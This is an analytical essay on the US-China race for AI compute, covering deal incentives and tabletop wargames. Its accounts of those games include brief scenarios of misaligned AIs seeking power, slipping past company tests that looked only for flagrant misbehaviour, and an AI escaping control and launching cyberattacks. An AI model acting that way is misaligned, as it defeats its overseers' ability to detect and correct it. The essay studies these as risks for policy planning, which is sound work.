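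Tom Davidson objects that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder", meaning compute that regulators keep away from dangerous research but that companies could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. The AI Futures Project takes this seriously and suggests, in *additional research for plan a*, working out a version that limits chips more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce. But that version would protect less against covert projects, because better algorithms would reach them while the permitted projects grew more slowly.

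### Does a lead make a deal more likely?

The larger America's lead, the more China gains from a deal that stops the race. One of the plan's defenders argued that China's compute disadvantage is too large, and the time too short, for its industrial strength to save it. But a larger lead also gives Washington less reason to offer equal terms. *AI 2040* doesn't really test this objection, because it is written so that America makes only wise choices while other countries follow their own interests.

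A simple calculation shows how the lead affects each side. Let p be America's chance of winning a race in which people keep control of AI, and q the chance that they lose control. Count victory as 1, and defeat or loss of control as 0. Racing is then worth p × (1 − q) to America and (1 − p) × (1 − q) to China. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, so an equal share of what remains is worth 0.425 to each country. America gains from signing if

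q > 1 − 0.425/p

| America's chance of winning | Risk above which America should sign | Risk above which China should sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 75% | 43% | any |
| 90% | 53% | any |

Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, so he could reasonably favor an equal deal even if the US had a large lead. A president who put that risk at 20% should refuse such a deal unless the two countries were nearly even in the race.

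Unequal terms could make a deal better than racing for both countries. Suppose victory is worth 1, and losing or extinction is worth 0. With a 20% risk of extinction and a 90% chance of American victory otherwise, racing is worth 0.72 to America and 0.08 to China, so a deal worth 0.85 in total could give both countries more. The chip lead therefore affects the terms of a deal more than whether one is possible. These values are crude. If losing to the other country is much better than extinction, both sides have more reason to race.

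With nearly equal chips, both countries would have reason to accept an equal deal at a fairly low level of risk, and neither could safely stop alone. But a near-equal balance in the 2030s might not last. If China expected its chip industry to overtake America's, it would have a reason to delay signing, while Washington would want to settle before its position got worse.

One reader objected that *AI 2040* explains why the deal would be good for China, but not why Xi Jinping and his inner circle would accept a deal that reduced their own power. The plan's defender replied that they could lose their power or their lives if China lost the race. He also acknowledged that China's government seems to regard AI as just an important economic and military technology, so this threat may not persuade it yet.

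### MIRI's agreement and proposals to remove the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a deal that doesn't depend on either side being ahead. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap and monitor the use of AI chips until people can build superintelligence safely. MIRI accepts that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and expects costs for industry and financial markets as well as a risk that inspections would leak sensitive information. It argues that racing is more dangerous than any of these.

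Under a strict cap on training, a country with ten times as many chips could serve more customers but couldn't train a larger model. The agreement would therefore suit two evenly matched countries just as well. It would also require America to give up more than China for the same protection, so American leaders would have to be very worried about superintelligence to sign.

*AI 2040* includes a similar option, a long shutdown called Plan S. The AI Futures Project objects mainly that the shutdown would probably break down eventually. Alexander makes the same argument, noting that the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He would rather use the time under an AI deal to solve alignment before the deal ends too.

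Some readers suggested destroying chip factories, EUV machines and many existing chips to make a breakdown of the deal less dangerous. One estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate another deal. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if everyone else had given up their chips. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

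### The chances of adoption

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo later discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had changed his estimate.

One reader of the launch post thought it took too little account of American politics. He expects that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands while making a deal with China, and that a government that didn't believe in it would see no need for a deal. There has been some official interest. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* described catastrophic risk as the reason AI had reached the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting.

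Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. If America had 144 million H100e, the rule would still leave 29 million for research, more than the 20 million China might have for all purposes. But several American companies would share those 29 million, while China could pool its chips in a single project.

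## How tabletop exercises represent chips, and what players did

In a tabletop exercise, the players decide whether the country with more chips races, stops or makes a deal. The organizers set in advance how many chips each side has, how quickly it gets more and what it can do with them. The same choice can therefore mean very different things under different rules.

### Turning chips into rules

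To represent a chip race in full, a game needs a starting stock for each team, a supply of new chips each turn, and a set of uses for them, such as research, safety work and serving customers. Events then change the numbers. In a game that followed *AI 2027* closely, they would do so roughly like this:

| Event | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | China gets fewer new chips each turn | The chips China already has |
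| Theft of a model | China's AI becomes as good as America's | Both countries' chips |
| Merger of American companies | One project gets most American chips | The national total |
| Loss of Taiwan's factories | America gets far fewer new chips | Existing data centers |
| Missile strikes on data centers | The stock of chips shrinks | The supply of new ones |

How much the supply of new chips matters depends on how much time the game covers. Suppose the United States starts with 7.2 times China's compute, as in Epoch AI's estimate, and then gets no new chips at all. If China's compute keeps growing about 1.75-fold a year, as it did in 2026, the American advantage shrinks as follows:

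| Time without new American chips | American compute compared with China's |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 times |
| 9 months | 4.7 times |
| 2 years | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 0.8 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because China also gets many of its chips from Taiwan. But the table shows why a blockade could decide the outcome of a game that covers a decade and hardly affect one that covers the last months before superintelligence.

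Few exercises keep such detailed accounts. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, compute determined how many AIs each company had. The AIs in OpenAI's data centers made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. These figures are close to OpenBrain's shares of world compute before and after the merger in *AI 2027*. One online simulation reduces the gap to a "compute parity" score, which is 35 on China's role card. The Chinese team's task is to reach parity or find another way to compete. RAND's exercises for officials are discussions of a prepared crisis, so the players have no chips to allocate.

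### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented of these games. It grew out of a role-play exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. It now has five versions, including an online game and an educational board game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research center that helped develop it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

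Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers two years. Each team takes up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's, and can keep them secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. "Radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI, is at the top of the tree. A team that builds it has to roll to find out whether it is safe.

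In the version used in these 43 games, a team's "AI R&D capacity" combines compute, researchers and data. China can raise its capacity by investing in chip factories, and Tencent can raise its own by funding university scholarships. The designers originally focused on talent because in 2019 the best researchers were gathering at DeepMind. Compute has since become the main source of inequality among AI developers, and the designers created a separate mechanism for it at a player's request.

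Combining chips and researchers in one number makes the game easier to play but limits what we can learn from it about the compute gap. The 43 games can show how people behave when their team is behind in AI, but not whether being short of chips leads to different choices than being short of researchers. That difference would matter most late in the race, once AIs do the research.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. Nineteen games were for university courses, other training courses or student groups. In others, the groups came from think tanks or other nonprofits (7 games), AI companies (4) and insurers (2). Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and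 none in China. Eight were entirely online.

### How players competed

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in research while the other led in hacking. A successful theft on the last turn could then erase a lead built over the whole game, and victims were often surprised. *AI 2027* is more favorable to the United States, which leads in research and eventually is far ahead in hacking too.

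Players on the Chinese government and company teams acted almost as one team. They spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. They therefore assumed the kind of centralization that *AI 2027* predicts, though nothing like it was publicly known to exist in China by late 2026.

American players found centralization harder. Their government often formed partnerships with AI companies late in the game, but the companies usually kept the final decision about using the AI. The government very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, the law behind the White House's merger plan in *AI 2027*. This result partly reflects the facilitators' own view of American politics, because they made American attempts at nationalization pass extra checks for opposition in Congress and legal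 challenges. It still seems to be some evidence against the scenario's slowdown ending, in which a merger restores OpenBrain's lead.

In about a third of the more recent games, chips were China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized TSMC's factories. American companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. China sometimes gained compute if it could restart production. The facilitators still concluded that Taiwan was important but rarely decided a game, and that supply disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

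The facilitators may have underestimated how much a halt in new chips would damage the American lead. A single turn without new chips would cut a sevenfold American advantage to less than threefold if China's supply kept growing. The loss looks milder in a game that treats chips as only one part of research capacity. The facilitators also acknowledged assuming that TSMC's Arizona factories would open in 2026 or 2027, although they expected 2028 when they wrote the paper.

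In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, by hacking or military force, to try to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators became much more worried about such a war after running the games. They think a country that expects to lose the AI race will feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guarantees its independence.

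How much a losing country would have to fear is open to dispute. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or defend itself reliably against them. If he is right, China could lose the race and still be safe from invasion. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are mistaken. Games are fairly good evidence about such beliefs. They suggest that informed people who imagine themselves in a losing country's position often think it would be unsafe, though games can't establish whether those people are right.

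### How often players cooperated or stopped

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Talks often began near the end, when players were short of time, and usually failed. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into inspections, but at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated anyway.

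When a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, which is the choice OpenBrain's committee faces. No team ever chose to wait. If the 43 games were independent samples, this would suggest that such players choose to wait less than about 7% of the time. Many of the players knew a lot about AI risk, and some teams had spent much of the game telling others how important safety was.

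However, the rules probably discouraged waiting. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, which is too long to represent a two-month lead or the roughly three months OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4 with an AI it can trust. Teams also often reached the top of the tree on the final turn, when they had no later turn to wait for. Several teams frequently got there at the same time, so waiting would have protected nobody if another team's AI was unsafe.

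Players were more willing to pause before they reached that level, and games in which they did so often ended better. The facilitators describe this as perhaps less realistic. Even when every party obeyed a treaty, a dice roll usually decided the ending, because nobody could be certain the AI was safe.

Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and both as more careful than the companies. In games that China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Over the years the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. This is surprising because they are three researchers in Britain and the United States who are committed to Western values. Their conclusion depends on whether the players, who were mostly European and American,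 portrayed China accurately.

### Limits that the facilitators acknowledge

The same three people designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper about it. They talked to one another throughout, so their impressions are not independent. They filled out a post-game form describing what had happened for only 17 of the 43 games, and they wrote client reports for roughly a quarter. For the rest, the paper relies heavily on memory, which is why it says that something happened in "most" or "quite a few" games but seldom gives a number.

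The players were mostly young, well educated and affluent. Many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubt that this comfort made their portrayals accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

The game also leaves out most startups, although OpenAI and Anthropic did much to shape the real race. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in the real world, so that players would take the possibility of rapid change seriously. They were later dismayed to find the game's pace closer to reality than their own forecasts.

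Intelligence Rising puts its players in a race from the start, so it can suggest what might happen in a race but not how likely one is. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore claims too much when it reports that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise covers months instead of years, so it is far better suited to showing how much a short lead matters.

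The organizers start the exercise after China has stolen an American model, so China always begins with a nearly equal AI, though with fewer chips. They chose this starting point because they don't expect governments to take extreme measures before the theft, and they think it unlikely that any AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. As a result, players never decide how to protect the first model, or whether China should steal it now or wait for a better one.

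Most sessions end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments react too slowly and the leading company ends up in control. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks happen in every session. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated into a world war.

The AI Futures Project doesn't publish how often each of these endings occurs. Every session begins with a theft and tight competition, so even a complete tally would cover only futures that start that way.

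### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two variants of the exercise come closer to testing how much a chip lead helps in negotiations. In one, which resembled Plan A, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humanity kept control easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other governments and companies behaved as the players expected them to, and the AIs won easily.

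A player who took part in both games thought the difference came from American compute and international influence. In the first game, America could keep racing without a deal and would probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

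In "Optimal China", China could put all its resources into closing the compute gap and be ahead on safety, but it had nothing to offer an American leader who didn't care about the risk of takeover. This fits the calculation for Plan A, in which a United States that is very likely to win a race gains from an equal deal only if it thinks the race would probably end in loss of control.

The timing also hurt China, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence, which is too little time to build a chip industry. At its 2026 growth rate, China's compute would grow only about 1.5-fold in nine months, and American compute would grow too.

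Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and an earlier push for a deal might have helped. This seems right, because every month of delay left China less time and gave the United States a better AI. But an earlier offer would not have made the American players care about takeover. China would still have had to persuade them that the danger was real, or make racing worse for them.

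The two games don't isolate the effect of chips. The player in charge of the AIs draws their goals from a range that includes aligned and misaligned ones, so the AIs may have been more dangerous in one game than the other. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power but obeyed some ethical limits. American companies' tests missed this because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehavior. The AIs in these exercises also become very persuasive early on, and the player who described both games wasn't sure real AIs would. If persuasion is that powerful, a country could lose control of its AIs no matter how many chips it has.

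### When missiles destroy data centers

In "Optimal China", conventional missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's compute. This suddenly made Taiwan much more important, although its chip output had not increased.

The reason is that new production matters more once existing chips are destroyed. If the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean forecast, one month's production adds about 7% to the total. If missiles then destroy four-fifths of the existing chips, the same month's production equals about 35% of what is left. A country that controlled most of the new supply could rebuild in a few months, while its rival would have only the chips that survived.

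A chip lead is less secure than it appears from national totals, because the American advantage consists mostly of chips in large, visible data centers. A strike on them could erase years of purchases. After such a strike, China would have a strong reason to seize or blockade Taiwan, and the United States would have an equally strong reason to defend it. *AI 2027* has the Pentagon plan strikes on Chinese data centers but doesn't explore how a successful strike would affect the value of Taiwan's factories.

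The same thing could happen without a war. If someone invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, existing chips would lose much of their value, and the country that could make the new chips would take the lead.

### RAND's exercises for officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which explore how the American government might respond to a crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants discuss a prepared scenario over two turns and recommend a response. Nobody plays China, so the exercises can show how Americans react to a Chinese move but not whether China would make it or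 how China would respond.

The "Two Moonshots" scenario bears most directly on the chip race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it believes it has already built AGI.

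Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic, and the chip supply offers a good check. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, $200 billion would buy about 11 million H100e, more than seven times the compute China probably acquired in 2026. Neither Huawei nor the smugglers could supply close to that much in a year. China could move faster by pooling chips it already has or by letting in the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, so an American official would learn more from signs of either than from the size of the budget.

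To help American companies, participants often proposed more investment and looser energy regulations. They also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. More electricity would help American companies use the chips they can buy, but more money would help China much less because its main problem is finding chips.

Participants disagreed most about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing usual government procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Participants more concerned about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. All of them had the same briefing, so a chip lead doesn't by itself determine what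 officials would do with it.

Girven thinks "Two Moonshots" shows how much even experienced policymakers struggle when they face technical and geopolitical uncertainty at once. One theme of the six runs was the need for credible ways to check technical claims. Estimates of chip supply could partly meet that need, since outsiders can count a data center's cooling units much more easily than they can judge whether a company has built AGI.

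Another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", begins with a massive cyberattack by an unknown attacker. In four runs, participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped human control. In the second turn, they learned that AIs were responsible. Any plan to protect a chip lead through secret sabotage carries a similar risk, because a government whose data centers suddenly failed might blame the wrong attacker, or retaliate against a rival for something an AI had done.

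### How much the exercises can show

An exercise can reveal options and obstacles that a writer might miss. Few written scenarios consider whether Brazil would support a Chinese treaty proposal, or how missile strikes would affect the value of Taiwan's factories. Exercises can also reveal gaps in preparation. RAND's participants wanted plans and technical expertise that they thought the government lacked, and officials can use that finding without knowing how likely the crisis is.

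Exercises can't easily show why a team lost. If a Chinese team with half of OpenBrain's compute always loses, the cause may be its shortage of chips, the nine-month deadline or the organizers' view of how much compute matters to research.

The samples are also too small to estimate probabilities. If participants chose the same response in three of RAND's six runs, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The largest set of RAND runs discussed here comes from *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about AI-made viruses. Smith and colleagues are waiting to judge which policies are best until RAND has run a single scenario enough times to identify trends.

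Confidentiality rules make the results harder to check. The player who compared the two versions of the AI Futures exercise couldn't reveal who else had played or which role he had taken. The rules help officials speak freely, but outsiders can't tell whether China lost because of its chips or because the person playing its leader made poor decisions.

### Repeating a game with different chip gaps

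No published results compare games that differ only in the chip gap. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a more scientific kind of wargame, in which organizers control the variables and run the game often enough to test a specific hypothesis. For the AGI race, they could give the American project two or five times its rival's compute, assign groups to the two versions at random, and keep the AI's goals and the starting date the same. They would then compare how often the American team slowed down in each version.

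Such a test would require many games. Suppose American teams slow down in 30% of games with a twofold advantage and 60% of games with a fivefold one. Organizers would need about 42 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. At four hours and 11 players per game, those 84 games would take 336 hours and more than 900 players. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach half that many games.

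A shorter exercise could answer a narrower question with much less effort. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe "decision games", in which people read a situation and explain what they would do. These take one or two hours and work well online. Organizers could give people the evidence against Agent-4 and tell some that DeepCent is two months behind and others that it is a year behind. If each person answered alone, 84 people could provide as many independent decisions as 84 full games. Their answers would show whether a longer lead makes people more willing to stop, although they wouldn't have to bargain with anyone or face the consequences of their decisions.

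Full games would still be needed to find out how China responds. Even a few games would be more informative if organizers ran the same session with two or three different chip shares and published the results. Changing the starting conditions isn't difficult. An animal-welfare group has already rewritten the AI Futures exercise around its own concerns, and "Optimal China" was also a variant. An obvious next version would begin two or three years before superintelligence, when China would still have time to acquire more chips or offer to stop acquiring them.

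War on the Rocks also proposes using AI systems as players, which would make thousands of runs practical. Organizers would first have to check that the AIs make roughly the same choices as experienced people in the same games. Otherwise the extra runs would measure very precisely how AI models play, but provide little evidence of what a president would do with a two-month lead.

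## What China specialists dispute

*AI 2027* treats China as a single actor that comes to want AGI and can send its chips wherever it likes. Many people who study Chinese AI policy doubt that the real China works this way. Most of them criticize the idea of an AGI race in general, but the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo discusses *AI 2027* by name in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Accepting some of these criticisms would make China weaker in the scenario, while accepting others would make it stronger.

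### Does Beijing want AGI?

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks China's leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He said on the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* that they consider AI transformative and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, but he doesn't think it is the overriding goal for most of them.

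China's main AI policy fits this description. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for "AI+", its program for spreading AI through the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China's population has shrunk for four straight years, which he thinks helps explain its interest in robots.

Matthew Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. He says the Communist Party wants both AGI and widespread use of AI, and expects each to help the other. Widespread use brings economic growth and political support, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Several local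 governments have AGI programs, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Much of this dispute is about how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, a believer in China's AGI ambitions argues with a skeptic. The skeptic points out that after the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the party's newspaper explained it as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects that planned data centers with just 1,024 chips, under a program that also covered the metaverse. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. These examples weaken some of Johnson's evidence, since a provincial "AGI" competition may have been about ordinary business software.

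The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 makes it harder to read "AGI" in Chinese policy as just another term for general-purpose models. Zilan Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan mentions the two separately and calls for China to "explore" ways of developing AGI. She considers Beijing only "AGI-curious", because AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary and the leaders have many nearer-term problems that they want AI to solve.

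Qian also warns against judging Chinese companies by whether they talk like American ones. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and it presented this work as a contribution to AI+. Chinese developers can therefore start automating AI research before Beijing decides to race, but without the extra chips that such a decision would bring.

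Spending suggests that Beijing hasn't made that decision. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips to robots and new materials. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on cloud and AI hardware, while Amazon's capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion. Chan cites estimates that American data centers and computing will attract at least a trillion dollars in 2027.

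ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy more chips. The skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but left them scattered across small data centers. The skeptic thinks anyone who expected AGI soon would have brought the chips together.

The best defense of *AI 2027* is that it doesn't have Beijing commit to AGI until mid-2026, so evidence from early 2025 can't refute it. But evidence from late 2026 shows that the scenario was at least too early. Beijing was still keeping most H200s out of the mainland, and there was no public sign of a Centralized Development Zone.

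Chinese leaders seem to be taking advanced AI more seriously as a security problem. That doesn't mean they are racing to build it, though Beijing may still change its mind. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. That month Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI risks. But he also presented AI development as a global effort and promised more help to poorer countries, according to ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

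### Would Beijing merge its AI companies?

China's record on AI policy gives some reason to doubt that it would pool its companies' chips. The government spent only about $300 million on an earlier AI "megaproject" and divided the money among dozens of small research projects. Triolo counted about a dozen major AI developers in China, with many more startups.

Local governments could make it harder to pool chips. Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia have all sponsored their own AGI institutes, programs or competitions. Johnson thinks the central government uses such efforts to test national policy. But a local government that has paid to attract AI companies has a reason to resist sending their chips elsewhere.

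In April 2025 China passed a law promising private companies stronger protection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the law signaled looser state control. They saw no sign of a large investment in an AGI Manhattan Project. Seizing companies' data centers would undo much of the confidence the law was supposed to create.

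The state has moved closer to AI companies since then. DeepSeek's founder refused outside money for years, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that a government chip fund, the Big Fund, was leading an investment of up to $7.35 billion in the company. The Information reported in June that DeepSeek had raised more than $7 billion. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Moonshot took money from state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai and from a state telecom company.

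These investments don't amount to pooling, because different parts of the state are funding competing companies. They are also small compared with the Centralized Development Zone, which has 2 million H100e in February 2027. If DeepSeek could spend all $7.35 billion on Nvidia hardware at the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, it would get about 415,000 H100e. But the government would find it easier to arrange a merger if it already owned part of each company.

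China also has a $295 billion plan for a national data center network that would use mostly domestic chips, according to *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026). If half the money went on chips at those prices, it would buy about 8 million H100e, roughly nine times what Huawei is making in 2026. Chip supply will therefore limit the plan more than the budget does. A national network also doesn't imply a single AGI project. According to China Daily, the existing computing network's long-term goal is to turn processing power into a public utility for users across the country.

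Beijing's guidance on buying chips is the clearest sign of state control, but its purpose is to make China self-sufficient. A government in a hurry to build AGI would let in every Nvidia chip it could get.

Domestic chipmakers have been coordinating more. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports in the state-run Global Times that more than ten chipmakers had products ready to run a new SenseTime model on the day of its release in November. This is progress on the software problems of DeepCent's mixed fleet, but running a small model on several kinds of chips is much easier than using them together to train a large one.

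Triolo doesn't rule out pooling. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, already approves AI data centers and tracks the country's compute. He thinks it could decide that the race had come down to one or two companies and give them the best access to chips, and that the US Commerce Department could do the same. He recognizes that *AI 2027* describes this situation. He objects that favoring those companies would make them targets for the rival government and increase the risk of war.

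The AI Futures Project considers it conservative to assume that China would pool its chips quickly, which answers the criticism that its forecast favors the United States too much. But the plot of *AI 2027* depends on a close rival to the United States, and China would have trouble becoming one without pooling.

### Is compute the right measure of the contest?

R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, thinks the country that puts AI to use across its economy will gain more than the one that builds the best model. "Is it locked in a lab somewhere? Is it usable?" he asked on the Brookings podcast. He compares AI to 5G mobile networks, which the United States built widely with hardware made elsewhere. He says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models because they cost about 5% as much.

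China also has much of what companies need to deploy AI in the physical world. VandeHei cites estimates that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, and that it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It is also the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 minerals important to energy and AI hardware.

Chan expects China to innovate faster in physical uses of AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, because it has the suppliers, a huge number of factories that can use the machines, and the data those machines collect. But he sees "no way" for Chinese companies to match American spending, compute and experimentation in the search for new AI methods.

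Compute is a poor measure of how much a country's hospitals or car factories will benefit from AI over ten years, but a much better measure of how fast its companies can do AI research, which is what matters in *AI 2027*. The critics who prefer to measure adoption mostly disagree with the scenario about how soon automated research will transform AI. If they accepted its dates, they would have less reason to object to its use of compute as a measure.

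Chinese AI developers themselves say that chips hold them back. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a January conference in Beijing where Alibaba's Lin Junyang described the American compute advantage. Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years at 20%, which he called very optimistic. Tencent's Yao Shunyu was more hopeful, but named chip production, especially lithography, and software for Chinese chips as the main bottlenecks.

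These statements are fairly credible, because companies don't usually gain customers by saying they are behind. But the speakers had some reason to emphasize the shortage. The moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for the industry. Yao thought Chinese researchers' reluctance to take risks mattered more than hardware.

Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues more broadly that a powerful party-state can gather the resources for an occasional success like DeepSeek, but that an industrial revolution needs many innovations in technology, business and institutions that build on one another. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik and still fell behind in the computer age. Such a weakness could matter a great deal in a contest lasting decades, but it matters less in a short race in which China can copy or steal what American companies invent.

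A shortage can also encourage new ideas. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like three years later, because a new chip takes about that long to develop. The two teams couldn't understand each other, and he regrets missing the chance to design a chip and a model together. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the consultant Kendra Schaefer says that US export controls are pushing Chinese policymakers to get more out of the compute they have. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe Chinese developers working around the shortage in both hardware and open models.

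Edelman considers a breakthrough that cuts the energy needed to run a model to 1% of what American models use. A country that kept the method to itself could make up for a very large chip shortage. But Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so American companies would probably learn the method and use it on far more chips.

Some Chinese scientists think AGI needs more than language and code. Qian describes a common view that an AI has to act in the physical world, learn from what happens and improve itself over many attempts. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes a test of this approach in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide. If these scientists are right, a rapid acceleration of software-only research would stall, and China's factories and robots could matter more than American data centers.

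Qian suspects that each country favors the theory that suits its resources. Chinese scientists have many robots and few chips, so they have a reason to prefer a route to AGI that depends less on chips, and American researchers have the opposite incentive. METR's evidence from Anthropic supports the American view, because AI there has already sped up AI research without robots, but it doesn't show that software research alone will lead to AGI.

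Triolo expected the pressure from export controls to ease as China's own chip production grew. So far this looks too optimistic, since Epoch AI's baseline forecast projects that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia through 2028. Chan's assessment has held up better. He thinks the controls are slowing Chinese AI now but have also given China a strong reason to build its own complete chip industry, which could make it less vulnerable later.

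### Do race scenarios help create a race?

Triolo describes the AGI arms race as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If each government believes that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, it has a reason to restrict the other's technology and work in secret. The other side then sees a threat and does the same. Triolo thinks Chinese officials know about this American idea but probably haven't worked through its full implications. He thinks that if they came to believe American companies were close to AGI, they might take action against Taiwan that they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

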